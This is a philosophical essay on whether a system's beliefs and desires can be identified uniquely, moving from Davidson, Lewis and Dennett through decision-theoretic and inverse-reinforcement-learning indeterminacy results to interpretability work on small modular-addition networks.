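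The model is good evidence that an interpreter can discover hidden psychological states, but it measures whether the child has learned a concept, not which one. For example, a triangle has two equal sides exactly when it has two equal angles, so the estimates of *p* and *c* will be the same whether the experimenter says the child has learned to recognise triangles with two equal sides or triangles with two equal angles.

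Suppes and Davidson also disagreed about whether choices alone reveal preferences. Davidson had argued that a man who takes an apple rather than a pear may prefer what is red, what is on his left, or what he saw first, and that an experimenter can't tell which without interpreting his speech. Suppes replied that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. He pointed out that physicists watching particles in a cloud chamber also have to exclude other causes, and that psychologists have measured animals' preferences among sugar solutions without using speech. Suppes is right that an experimenter can test whether the man prefers what is on his left, by moving the apple to the right. But rearranging the fruit can't distinguish between two readings that agree about every arrangement, as the permuted ones do.

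Dennett's doubts about the brain were closer to Davidson's. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), he considered the idea that the brain stores beliefs as something like sentences, which a scientist might learn to read or even to write. Suppose surgeons insert into Tom's brain the sentence that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. A friend asks whether he has any siblings, and Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom has no name to give and no memories of a brother. If he is still thinking normally, he will take back what he said. Dennett argued that if Tom instead keeps repeating the sentence without connecting it to anything else he thinks, he doesn't believe it. So the surgeons could know exactly which sentence is in Tom's brain and still be wrong about what he believes.

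A system can also have a belief without any matching sentence inside it. Dennett's example, which Byrne calls something of a cliché in the philosophy of mind in *Interpretivism*, is a chess program that someone describes as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description fits how the program plays, but a programmer who searched the code would find no such instruction, because the tendency comes from many other rules and calculations working together.

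Internal facts can still matter to interpreters who think as Dennett and Davidson did. Byrne discusses a case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores an enormous list of what a typical human would do after each possible history and stimulus, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable but notes that an interpreter who discovered how the body was controlled could take that into account without changing her method. Used this way, internal facts help her decide whether there is a mind to interpret, but not which of two readings of that mind is correct.

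### Can two readings tie?

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis posed the problem using an imaginary man called Karl: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." "The rest" is what Karl believes, desires and means. He then proposed six principles that a solution should satisfy.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life history, which is roughly what the interpreter would have believed and desired in his place. |
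| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. |
| Truthfulness | His sentences have meanings on which he generally tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same. |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones. |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. |
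| Triangle | His attitudes come out the same whether the interpreter states them in her own language or in Karl's. |

Of the six principles, only charity, rationalization and manifestation connect Karl's attitudes to the physical facts, and the facts they use are his history, behaviour and dispositions to speak. Lewis allowed the interpreter to look at Karl's brain, but none of the six principles covers what to look for there. Similarly, someone interpreting a network can have a record of every activation and still need a rule for which activations support which reading.

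Lewis accepted that Karl might be so confused that no reading satisfied all the principles and several compromises did equally well. He also accepted that the principles might not settle the grammar of Karl's language or what its individual words refer to. He would not accept two perfect solutions that disagreed about what Karl believes, wants, or means by whole sentences. He called this a credo. If someone proved that the known constraints allow two such solutions, he wrote, they would have proved that some constraint is still missing. He therefore wasn't claiming that his six principles exclude every rival, only that the right principles would, whatever they turn out to be. (He later added one about how natural the attributed contents are.)

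This makes Lewis's position hard to refute, because he can treat any counterexample as a sign that the list of constraints is incomplete. The position is reasonable for people, because most of us are more confident that Karl has definite beliefs than that any philosopher has listed all the constraints on them. Nobody has the same confidence about a network. Someone who applied the credo to the coffee drinker would be assuming that it definitely wants one drink rather than the other, which is part of what the interpreter was trying to establish.

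Dennett took the opposite view. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he wrote that rival interpretations could always, in principle, tie for first place, and that no further fact would then settle what the system really believed. He presented this as an extension of Quine's thesis from outward behaviour to what the parts inside a system do, so he would not have expected a record of activations to break every tie. Byrne quotes him as holding that all there is to believing something is being a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief. On this theory, if two interpretations tie for best, nothing else could make one of them right and the other wrong.

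A tie of this kind is compatible with the view that physical facts determine mental ones. Byrne considers two physical duplicates in identical surroundings and asks whether an interpreter might say that one holds a certain belief and the other doesn't. He answers that the interpreter should call it indeterminate whether either holds the belief, so the duplicates are still mentally alike.

John Searle thought that any argument with this conclusion must start from a false premise. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), he pointed out that a speaker knows in her own case that by "rabbit" she means rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. He concluded that if all the facts about behaviour fit both, there must be more to meaning than behaviour. Quine thought that such a speaker is just using her own language in the ordinary way. The sentence "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" sounds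 undeniable to her, but it can also be true under a permuted reading of her language.

Even if Searle is right, his argument assures an outside interpreter only that there is a fact about what the speaker means. The speaker can tell her "I mean whole rabbits", but she could use a rival dictionary to reinterpret that sentence too. Likewise, a network's sentence about what it wants is more behaviour to interpret. Searle's argument also starts from something that each person can supposedly confirm about themselves, which no researcher can confirm for a network.

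### A running list of a network's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, turns Lewis's problem into a research programme. He distinguishes the behavioural interpretation of Quine, Davidson and Dennett from Lewis's physical interpretation, and adds computational interpretation for AI. In computational interpretation, the interpreter works out a network's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

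Lewis had said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task". Chalmers says this is largely because people know so little about Karl's brain. He says the task is more realistic for AI systems, because researchers can know nearly everything about what a network computes. But in the passage Byrne quotes, Lewis gave another reason. He was asking how the physical facts make it the case that Karl has his beliefs, not how anyone could find out what those beliefs are. A complete record of a network's activations removes the obstacle that Chalmers describes, but researchers still have to answer Lewis's question before they can use the record to identify the network's attitudes.

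Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify whole attitudes, not just the concepts a network is using. A network whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a network that represents a war starting might believe that it has started, aim to start it, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70.

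Chalmers calls the programme's central challenge thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of a network's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete list is probably impossible, since anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the logger would have to list only active or important attitudes. Chalmers would also like it to record which attitudes were the reasons for others, and which mechanisms produced them.

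Chalmers thinks thought logging may be possible because philosophers have theories of what gives mental states their contents, although none is complete. Most of these theories rely on information, on use, or on both. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, it represents whatever the behaviour it produces is directed at. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition and democracy, and that use works better for those concepts but "often" leaves "many indeterminacies". He doesn't return to these indeterminacies when he answers a dozen or so objections later in the paper.

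*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, makes rival interpretations its main objection. According to interpretivism, an agent's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well, so there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a thought logger to recover. Its output would then depend on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that defenders of the programme must either give up interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

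The objection is that because the evidence fits several logs, no single log is the true one. An interpretivist can't easily resist that step. Byrne defines interpretivism as the thesis, which philosophers can know without investigation, that someone believes exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge them to believe. If the interpreter has all the permitted evidence and still can't decide between two logs, then on this view no further fact makes one of them the true log.

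Someone who rejects interpretivism can accept the tie and deny that it matters. Suppose a state's content depends on what normally causes it. Then the state that switches on in the drinker when coffee reaches the cup is about coffee. A reading on which it is about tea may make equally good sense of every press, but on this theory fitting the behaviour doesn't give a state its content.

This reply is more convincing for perception than for wants. For the drinker's state, it leaves only the short list of coffee, hot drinks and a sensor reading. For desire, Chalmers cites the principle that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This is a use principle, so it fixes desires only relative to beliefs, and anything left unsettled about the beliefs can leave the desires unsettled too. Wants might inherit their contents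 from perception, as Chalmers suggested for Karl's thoughts about distant places, but this would help only if a researcher could show that the network's goals and perceptions share concepts.

Rejecting interpretivism in Byrne's sense doesn't always avoid the objection either. Byrne says that Lewis was "certainly not an interpretivist", because Lewis was asking what determines Karl's attitudes, not what anyone would judge them to be. But on Lewis's theory, too, Karl's attitudes are whatever best satisfies a set of principles, so if there were two perfect solutions, Karl would have no unique log. The objection applies to every theory on which having an attitude depends on overall fit, whether or not the theory involves an interpreter.

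When several readings tie for best, a thought logger could print only the entries they all share and mark the rest as indeterminate. The log would lose nothing if the readings differed only in their scale for the strength of desires. But if the network believed a war had started on one reading, and was trying to start one on another, the log would mark the entry its readers most needed as indeterminate.

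## How many different goals fit the same behaviour, and does the code settle it?

Decision theorists and computer scientists have worked out how many different wants fit the same preferences or actions. They describe wants with numbers, such as a desirability for each piece of news an agent might hear or a reward for each step it might take, and then look for other numbers that fit just as well.

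### A doubtful supporter and a confident one

Davidson based his unified account of meaning, belief and desire on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent ranks propositions by how much she would like to learn that they are true. Suppose a football supporter has missed the cup final, which can't end in a draw, and is waiting for the result. She would rather hear that her team won than hear nothing, and rather hear nothing than hear that it lost.

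On one reading, she gives a win and a loss probability 1/2 each, with desirabilities 1 and −1. On another, she gives a win probability 3/4 and desirability 2/3, and a loss probability 1/4 and desirability −2. The desirability of hearing nothing is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- First reading: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0
- Second reading: 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0

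In both readings, the supporter ranks a win first, no news second and a loss last. In the first, the supporter is unsure of the result and has as much to gain as to lose, but in the second, they expect a win and would take a defeat badly.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that this freedom is general. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, gives the result as a pair of equations. Take any probabilities P and desirabilities D that fit an agent's preferences, on a scale where no news has desirability 0. For any number *c* that keeps 1 + *c*D(X) safely above zero for every proposition X, the following fit equally well:

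P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + *c*D(X))

D′(X) = D(X) × (1 + *c*) / (1 + *c*D(X))

With *c* = 1/2, the supporter's probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4, and her desirabilities become 1 and −3. Multiplying both desirabilities by 2/3, which only changes the unit, gives the second reading.

In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker uses "value" to mean probability multiplied by desirability. Apart from the change of unit, the equations leave every proposition's value unchanged and add *c* times that value to its probability. Desirability is value divided by probability, so D becomes D/(1 + *c*D), which rises whenever D rises. The ranking therefore stays the same, and ranking more propositions won't reveal the right *c*. For the cup final, *c* can be any number between −1 and 1, and the supporter's probability of a win can be anything between 0 and 1.

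The freedom would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, but Joyce thinks reasonable preferences have limits. An interpreter can do better by asking about prospects with an "if" in them. Suppose the supporter may also get a free dinner that evening.

| Outcome | First reading: probability, desirability | Second reading: probability, desirability |
|---|---|---|
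| win, dinner | 1/4, 1 | 3/8, 2/3 |
| win, no dinner | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 0 |
| loss, dinner | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 0 |
| loss, no dinner | 1/4, −1 | 1/8, −2 |

The second reading again comes from the first with *c* = 1/2, so the two agree about every piece of news. Now the interpreter offers her a choice between dinner only if her team wins and dinner only if it loses. On the first reading, dinner only if it wins is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, and dinner only if it loses is also worth 0, so she has no preference. On the second reading, the probability of a win is 5/8, so dinner only if it wins is worth 5/8 × 2/3 + 3/8 × (−2) = −1/3. Dinner only if it loses is still worth 0, so she will choose it.

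Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, proved that rational preferences over a rich enough set of such conditional prospects determine an agent's probabilities completely and her desirabilities up to the choice of scale. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, had given axioms for choices under risk that also let an experimenter measure the two separately. But these methods require the interpreter to know more. She can't offer someone dinner *if* his team loses until she knows how to say "if" in his language, which a radical interpreter doesn't know at the start.

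Joyce prefers to add evidence about belief. If an agent also ranks propositions by how confident she is in them, and the ranking meets certain conditions, only one set of probabilities fits it. He rejects the idea that preferences must settle everything about belief, which he considers a leftover from behaviourism. He points out that a Buddhist who had extinguished all her desires could still think some events unlikely. If he is right, Jeffrey's freedom is mostly underdetermination, because there is a fact about how confident the supporter is, but it can't be worked out from her preferences between pieces of news.

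Even a theorem that yields a single probability function assumes a rule for combining beliefs with desires. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* considers changing that rule too. In one example, each probability *p* is replaced with a degree of belief 9*p* + 1, so that belief runs from 1 to 10. If an agent multiplies each outcome's utility *u* by this number and then subtracts *u*, the result is (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*. This is nine times the ordinary figure, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

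### Rewards on a four-square grid

Inverse reinforcement learning is computer science's version of the interpreter's task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each step an agent might take, and the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the inverse problem, a researcher observes the policy and tries to infer the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of several kinds.

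Suppose a robot starts in the top-left square, A, of a two-by-two grid. Square B is to its right, C is below it, and G is diagonally opposite. The robot can move to a neighbouring square or walk into a wall and stay put, and the run ends at G. It always reaches G in two moves, sometimes through B and sometimes through C. The obvious reward that fits this behaviour is 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, either route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

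A reward of 0 for every step also fits, because it makes every route equally good. A researcher can rule it out by assuming that the robot sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best, since a robot with that reward would then wander.

Even under that assumption, other rewards fit the same behaviour. In potential-based shaping, the researcher picks a number Φ for each square, using 0 for the final square, and adds 0.9 × Φ(next square) − Φ(current square) to the reward for each step. If Φ is 10 for B and 0 elsewhere, the rewards change as follows.

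| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to G | 1 | −9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |
| stay in B | 0 | −1 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to G | 1 | 1 |

The route through B is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, and so is the route through C, though someone who saw only the shaped rewards might think the robot was trying to reach B. If the robot stayed in B for ever, the small penalties would eventually cancel the 9 it got for arriving. Shaping later takes away whatever it adds on arrival at a square, so the total for a whole run changes only by the Φ of the starting square, which is the same for every route from that square.

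The full range of rewards that fit is much wider. Skalse and colleagues proved that someone who knows every best action in every square can still choose a value for each square almost freely. The reward for each best action, plus the discounted value of the next square, only has to equal the current square's value. For every other action, that total has to be lower, by any amount. The penalty for walking into a wall could be 0.01 or 1,000 and the robot would take the same routes, although it would be far more averse to walls with the larger penalty.

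A robot's behaviour reveals more about its goal if it makes mistakes. If it takes better actions more often than worse ones, according to a formula the researcher knows, the rate of each mistake shows how much the robot loses by it. Comparisons can help even more. If a person with these preferences says whether a single step from A to B is better than no step, her answer distinguishes the shaped reward of 9 from the original 0. Skalse and colleagues found that, in an idealised model, unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour leave only the reward for impossible steps undetermined.

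Two rewards can also fit the same behaviour but lead to different behaviour when the surroundings change. Suppose the floor at A is so slippery that the robot lands in B half the time and in C half the time, whatever it tries to do. A reward of 5 for landing in B and −5 for landing in C averages 0, so the robot's behaviour doesn't distinguish it from a reward of 0 for both. If someone dries the floor, a robot with the first reward will head for B, while one with the second will have no preference, so what the robot does then gives more evidence about which reward it has.

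### When the agent might be irrational

These results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or makes mistakes in ways the researcher already understands. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption because people are irrational in many systematic ways. They described an agent as a pair made up of a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into a policy and includes any biases. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward into the observed policy.

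Every reward fits the behaviour when paired with some planner. The proof takes one line, because a researcher can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it is given. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the researcher knows what the agent would do in every situation. If the robot on the grid now always goes right and then down, at least five pairs of planner and reward fit its behaviour.

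| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| to reach G | finds the best route |
| nothing | makes these moves regardless of reward |
| to make exactly the moves it makes | takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| to avoid exactly the moves it makes | takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| to avoid reaching G | finds the worst route |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate. The last comes from the first by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner fully anti-rational, so that it does as badly as it can by the reversed reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair gives another pair that fits the same behaviour.

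*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares preferences with physics, where two theories may make identical predictions. It points out that no data will ever change the relative probability of two such theories, and that this doesn't matter for prediction, because either theory will do. It matters much more with preferences when somebody wants to help. On the first reading of the robot, a helper should clear the robot's way to G, and on the last, she should block it. Reversing the sign is worse in this respect than exchanging coffee and tea throughout the drinker's mind, which left the advice about what to serve unchanged.

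Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the danger in terms of regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward. If a helper knows nothing about the true reward, then for any policy she follows there is some reward on which her regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, and the main result of *Occam's razor* is that this doesn't work here. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. The argument has two steps:

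1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the policy with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a line or two of code, for example "reward 1 for the move this policy would make, and 0 for any other".

The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so a pair and its reversal are about equally simple.

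The result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the true pair, while every other pair would need a long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations in their argument be short to write, though they admit that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. They also found that measures of simplicity that count running time don't remove the problem.

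They don't prove that a sensible account of a human being is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, and offer this as a conjecture. Their reason is that such an account would have to include a mass of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. One reviewer, in the reviews that NIPS published of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), called the corresponding assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, but found the reply convincing. (NIPS is a machine-learning conference, since renamed NeurIPS.)

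The conjecture seems plausible for people but less so for simple machines. On a grid with a million squares, the shortest description of the robot's moves might well be "take the shortest route to G". The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would leave a tie instead of favouring the wrong answer. But the tie between wanting to reach G and wanting to avoid it but perversely failing would remain for any agent, however simple.

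Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must rely on shared assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson's charity is an assumption of this kind. An interpreter who attributes as much rationality as she can will reject the anti-rational robot at once. She will have more difficulty with a smoker who says he wants to quit. He may want to quit but have a weak will, or he may want to smoke and find it easier to say otherwise. The first account makes him partly irrational and the second makes him insincere, and charity doesn't determine which fault to attribute.

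### Reading the program

So far the researcher has known only what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the researcher can also read the agent's algorithm. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money or because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win.

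If Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she seems to want him to win. The two programs make the same choice in this hand. The code distinguishes them, but only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Seeing more hands would also help distinguish them, because the programs would act differently when Bob looked nervous.

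Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is enough to predict its output for any input. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, including which part passes information to which. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what each part means, for example that one part holds the agent's beliefs, another holds its preferences, and a third selects actions. Black-box knowledge doesn't reveal the algorithm, as with the two multiplication programs. Armstrong argued that white-box knowledge doesn't reveal the labels for the parts either, because they aren't written in the algorithm.

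He illustrated this with a diagram of an agent in which observations flow into a "beliefs" part and a "preferences" part, and both feed an action selector. If the labels were erased, someone could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and the arrows would still match. They could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two parts only pass information along and the action selector does everything else. This version is simpler because it needs no detailed boundaries between the parts, and it is close to the robot that wants nothing.

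We may learn little about what a program wants from its code. For example, a very small program might store the number 3 for "left" and 7 for "right", with one instruction that returns the action with the larger number. An interpreter can describe this same code in two ways. She can call the numbers rewards and say that the program goes right because that is the best option, or she can call them costs and say that the program ought to minimise them but perversely picks the largest.

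Changing one of the numbers won't help the interpreter, just as it didn't with the coffee drinker. If she rewrites the instruction to return the smaller number, the program's choices reverse, but this fits both readings. She has made a rational agent perverse on the first reading and a perverse agent rational on the second. An anchor helped with the drinker but doesn't help here. Suppose each number matches the coins that the agent gets for that action. The interpreter then knows that the numbers are about coins, but the agent could still be seeking coins or failing to avoid them.

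She could reply that the perverse reading depends on a misuse of "want". On the principle Chalmers cites, an agent desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true, so an agent that reliably collects coins wants coins. That seems a good reason to reject the complete reversal, though it comes from the meaning of "want" and not from the code. But an interpreter who applied the principle to every action would have to say that people want the results of all their bad habits. She needs to count some actions as failures, and she can't identify them from the principle alone.

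Reading the code can still settle other questions. For example, two programs could steer the robot across the grid and make the same move from every square. One holds a list of moves: from A go right, from B go down, from C go right. The other stores a 1 for G and a map, works out where each route leads, and takes the one with the best total. Someone who reads the code will find that only the second program compares outcomes. A black-box observer, who sees only the moves, could describe either program as searching for a route to G.

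She can confirm this by intervening. In the second program, moving the stored 1 from G to C sends the robot to C from every other square. The first program has no single number that does this, so she would have to rewrite the moves one at a time. The first program's code therefore rules out the claim that it chooses moves by evaluating where they lead. It doesn't rule out every planner and reward pair, since someone can still say that the program wants nothing, or that it wants to make exactly the moves it lists.

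### Could preferences be a natural part of the description?

Some readers of Armstrong's proposal doubted that the algorithm would contain anything to label. One suggested that an agent's preferences might be a function of many of its variables at once, computed only by people observing the agent and never by the agent itself. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a system, but thought that once somebody had defined them, they might still turn out to be a natural abstraction, meaning a way of dividing up the system that fits its structure. He suggested requiring, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. With enough requirements like this, few parts of an agent could qualify as its preferences.

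Another reader objected to the claim about simplicity. Programmers divide code into parts because it makes programs shorter, and preferences are a useful part to separate. When ice hockey teams change ends for the second period, a description that keeps a team's aim separate from its skating and passing needs only one change, which is the net the team is aiming for. A description that mixed them would have to be rewritten. The reader argued that if people find preferences a useful abstraction for predicting each other, an AI system probably would too.

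Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description probably doesn't separate preferences from everything else, and that preferences may look simple to us only because we already know how to read minds. He left open whether a few added assumptions would be enough to find an agent's preferences, or whether those preferences would be too tangled with its beliefs and biases, but he thought the question was worth testing.

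The hockey example makes it more believable that some agents have a boundary between what they want and how they pursue it, and that an outsider could find it. It is less useful against the reversed reading. Someone can describe a team as wanting the puck in its own net and playing as badly as it can, and change one entry in the description when the teams switch ends. This description puts the boundary in the same place and is almost as short.

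## What has looking inside networks ruled out?

The two programs for the grid robot were easy to tell apart because each was only a few lines long. A trained network can contain billions of numbers, and nobody wrote it line by line, so researchers have to discover what it computes. They have done this for several small networks and, less completely, for a few larger ones. Their results are the strongest evidence that an interpreter learns something by looking inside.

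### A list of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reason for looking beyond behaviour. He described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without thinking. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in that time and keep the strings in which one party always replies sensibly. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

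Nobody could build this machine. Even with only a thousand possible remarks for the questioner at each turn, a twenty-turn conversation would need 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But the list is finite, so the machine is possible in principle, and Block needed only that. He said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

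Block argued that this conclusion doesn't disqualify beings that work differently from humans. Martians could have quite different mental machinery and still be intelligent, because his view rules out some kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind. He also denied that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Spectators will think he is a genius until they find out his method, and they can change their minds without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

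Block's machine shows that two systems can be disposed to say exactly the same things even though only one of them reasons. An interpreter who opened the machine, like one who opened the body run from Mars, would learn only that there was no reasoning inside to interpret.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, used Block's argument to challenge researchers at Microsoft. They had given GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, tasks modelled on psychologists' tests, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objected that psychologists can trust such tests with children because they already know that a child's brain works much like an adult's. Nobody has that knowledge about a language model, and a longer version of Block's list could pass Microsoft's tests too.

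A language model can answer questions that nobody foresaw, so it isn't a list. Grzankowski doubted that this flexibility was enough. He borrowed a story from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to send replies. The octopus has no script, but nothing connects its signals with the coconuts and trees that the islanders write about.

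According to Grzankowski, the octopus lacks an internal state that it uses *because of* what the state means. He took his account of such states from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state of an animal's brain reliably occurs when ripe fruit is overhead. If the animal learns to reach up whenever it is in that state, and learns this because the state occurs with fruit, then on Dretske's theory the state represents fruit. To show that a network has a state like this, a researcher has to find it, discover what it occurs with and check that the network uses it.

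In Grzankowski's first example, researchers gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 117 million weights, an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to somebody. The model supplies the missing name, "Mary". It might represent John as the giver and use the fact that people rarely give things to themselves, or it might pick the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues traced the calculation in 2022 and found three main groups of components. One detects the repeated name, another suppresses it, and the third copies the remaining name. Grzankowski concluded that this process doesn't amount to understanding the verb "give".

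Wang's group chose the labels "name" and "repeated", but these describe words on the page, so anyone can check them. A careful experimenter might also have reached the same conclusion without looking inside the network, with a prompt such as "After John and Mary went to John's flat, she gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible answer is "John", but the rule about repeated names predicts "Mary". Internal evidence would be more impressive if it separated two explanations that predict the same answer to every question.

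### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked for such a case in networks that add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and two networks that answer every one correctly give the same answers.

In the usual account, a network does modular addition much as we add hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The 10 is at 300 degrees and the 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

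Zhong and colleagues described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is on the line through the centre from 15 degrees to 195 degrees. The halfway points for 6 and 7, and for every other pair that adds up to 1, are on the same line. Each total has its own line, so a network can find the answer by finding the line nearest to the halfway point, much as one can tell which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

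The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, where all the lines meet, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest. The correct answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are in the Clock algorithm, but in the Pizza algorithm it is proportional to |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between them. This factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7, which are 30 degrees apart, and 0.26 for 10 and 3, which are 150 degrees apart.

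Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Model A combined its inputs using fixed weights, while Model B could learn how much weight to give each input. They measured gradient symmetricity, which compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the stored position of the first number and of the second. The responses should match if the network uses the Pizza algorithm and differ if it uses the Clock algorithm. They also measured distance irrelevance, which is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the two numbers, and near 1 when it doesn't.

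| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | responses differ | responses match | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | usually 0.4 to 1 | usually 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The second measurement uses only the scores for the answers, which could count as behaviour. Both networks store the numbers on several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues also intervened by removing all but one circle from Model A, which then answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly. It failed completely at particular distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles, it scored 91.4%. Model B scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

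Later research suggests that these two networks, which seemed to compute one function with two algorithms, actually use the same one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped the neurons that work with the same circle and studied each group's activations as a whole. In both networks, the activations for all the pairs of numbers formed a flat disc of the kind that the Pizza algorithm produces, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers then trained hundreds more networks and found almost no difference between the two designs. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that both networks use one abstract algorithm,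 despite low-level differences.

The dispute is partly over how alike two calculations must be to count as the same algorithm. The differences that Zhong's group measured still stand, but the disc found in the first layer of both networks suggests that "Clock" was the wrong name for what Model B does. The dispute also shows that full access to a network's internals may not settle what it is doing. Both groups had every number in both networks, but they disagreed because they had chosen different things to measure.

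They do agree that the networks represent numbers as points on circles. This rules out the reading closest to Block's machine, that a network has stored 3,481 separate answers. Removing a circle causes errors at regular distances, which wouldn't happen if each answer were stored separately.

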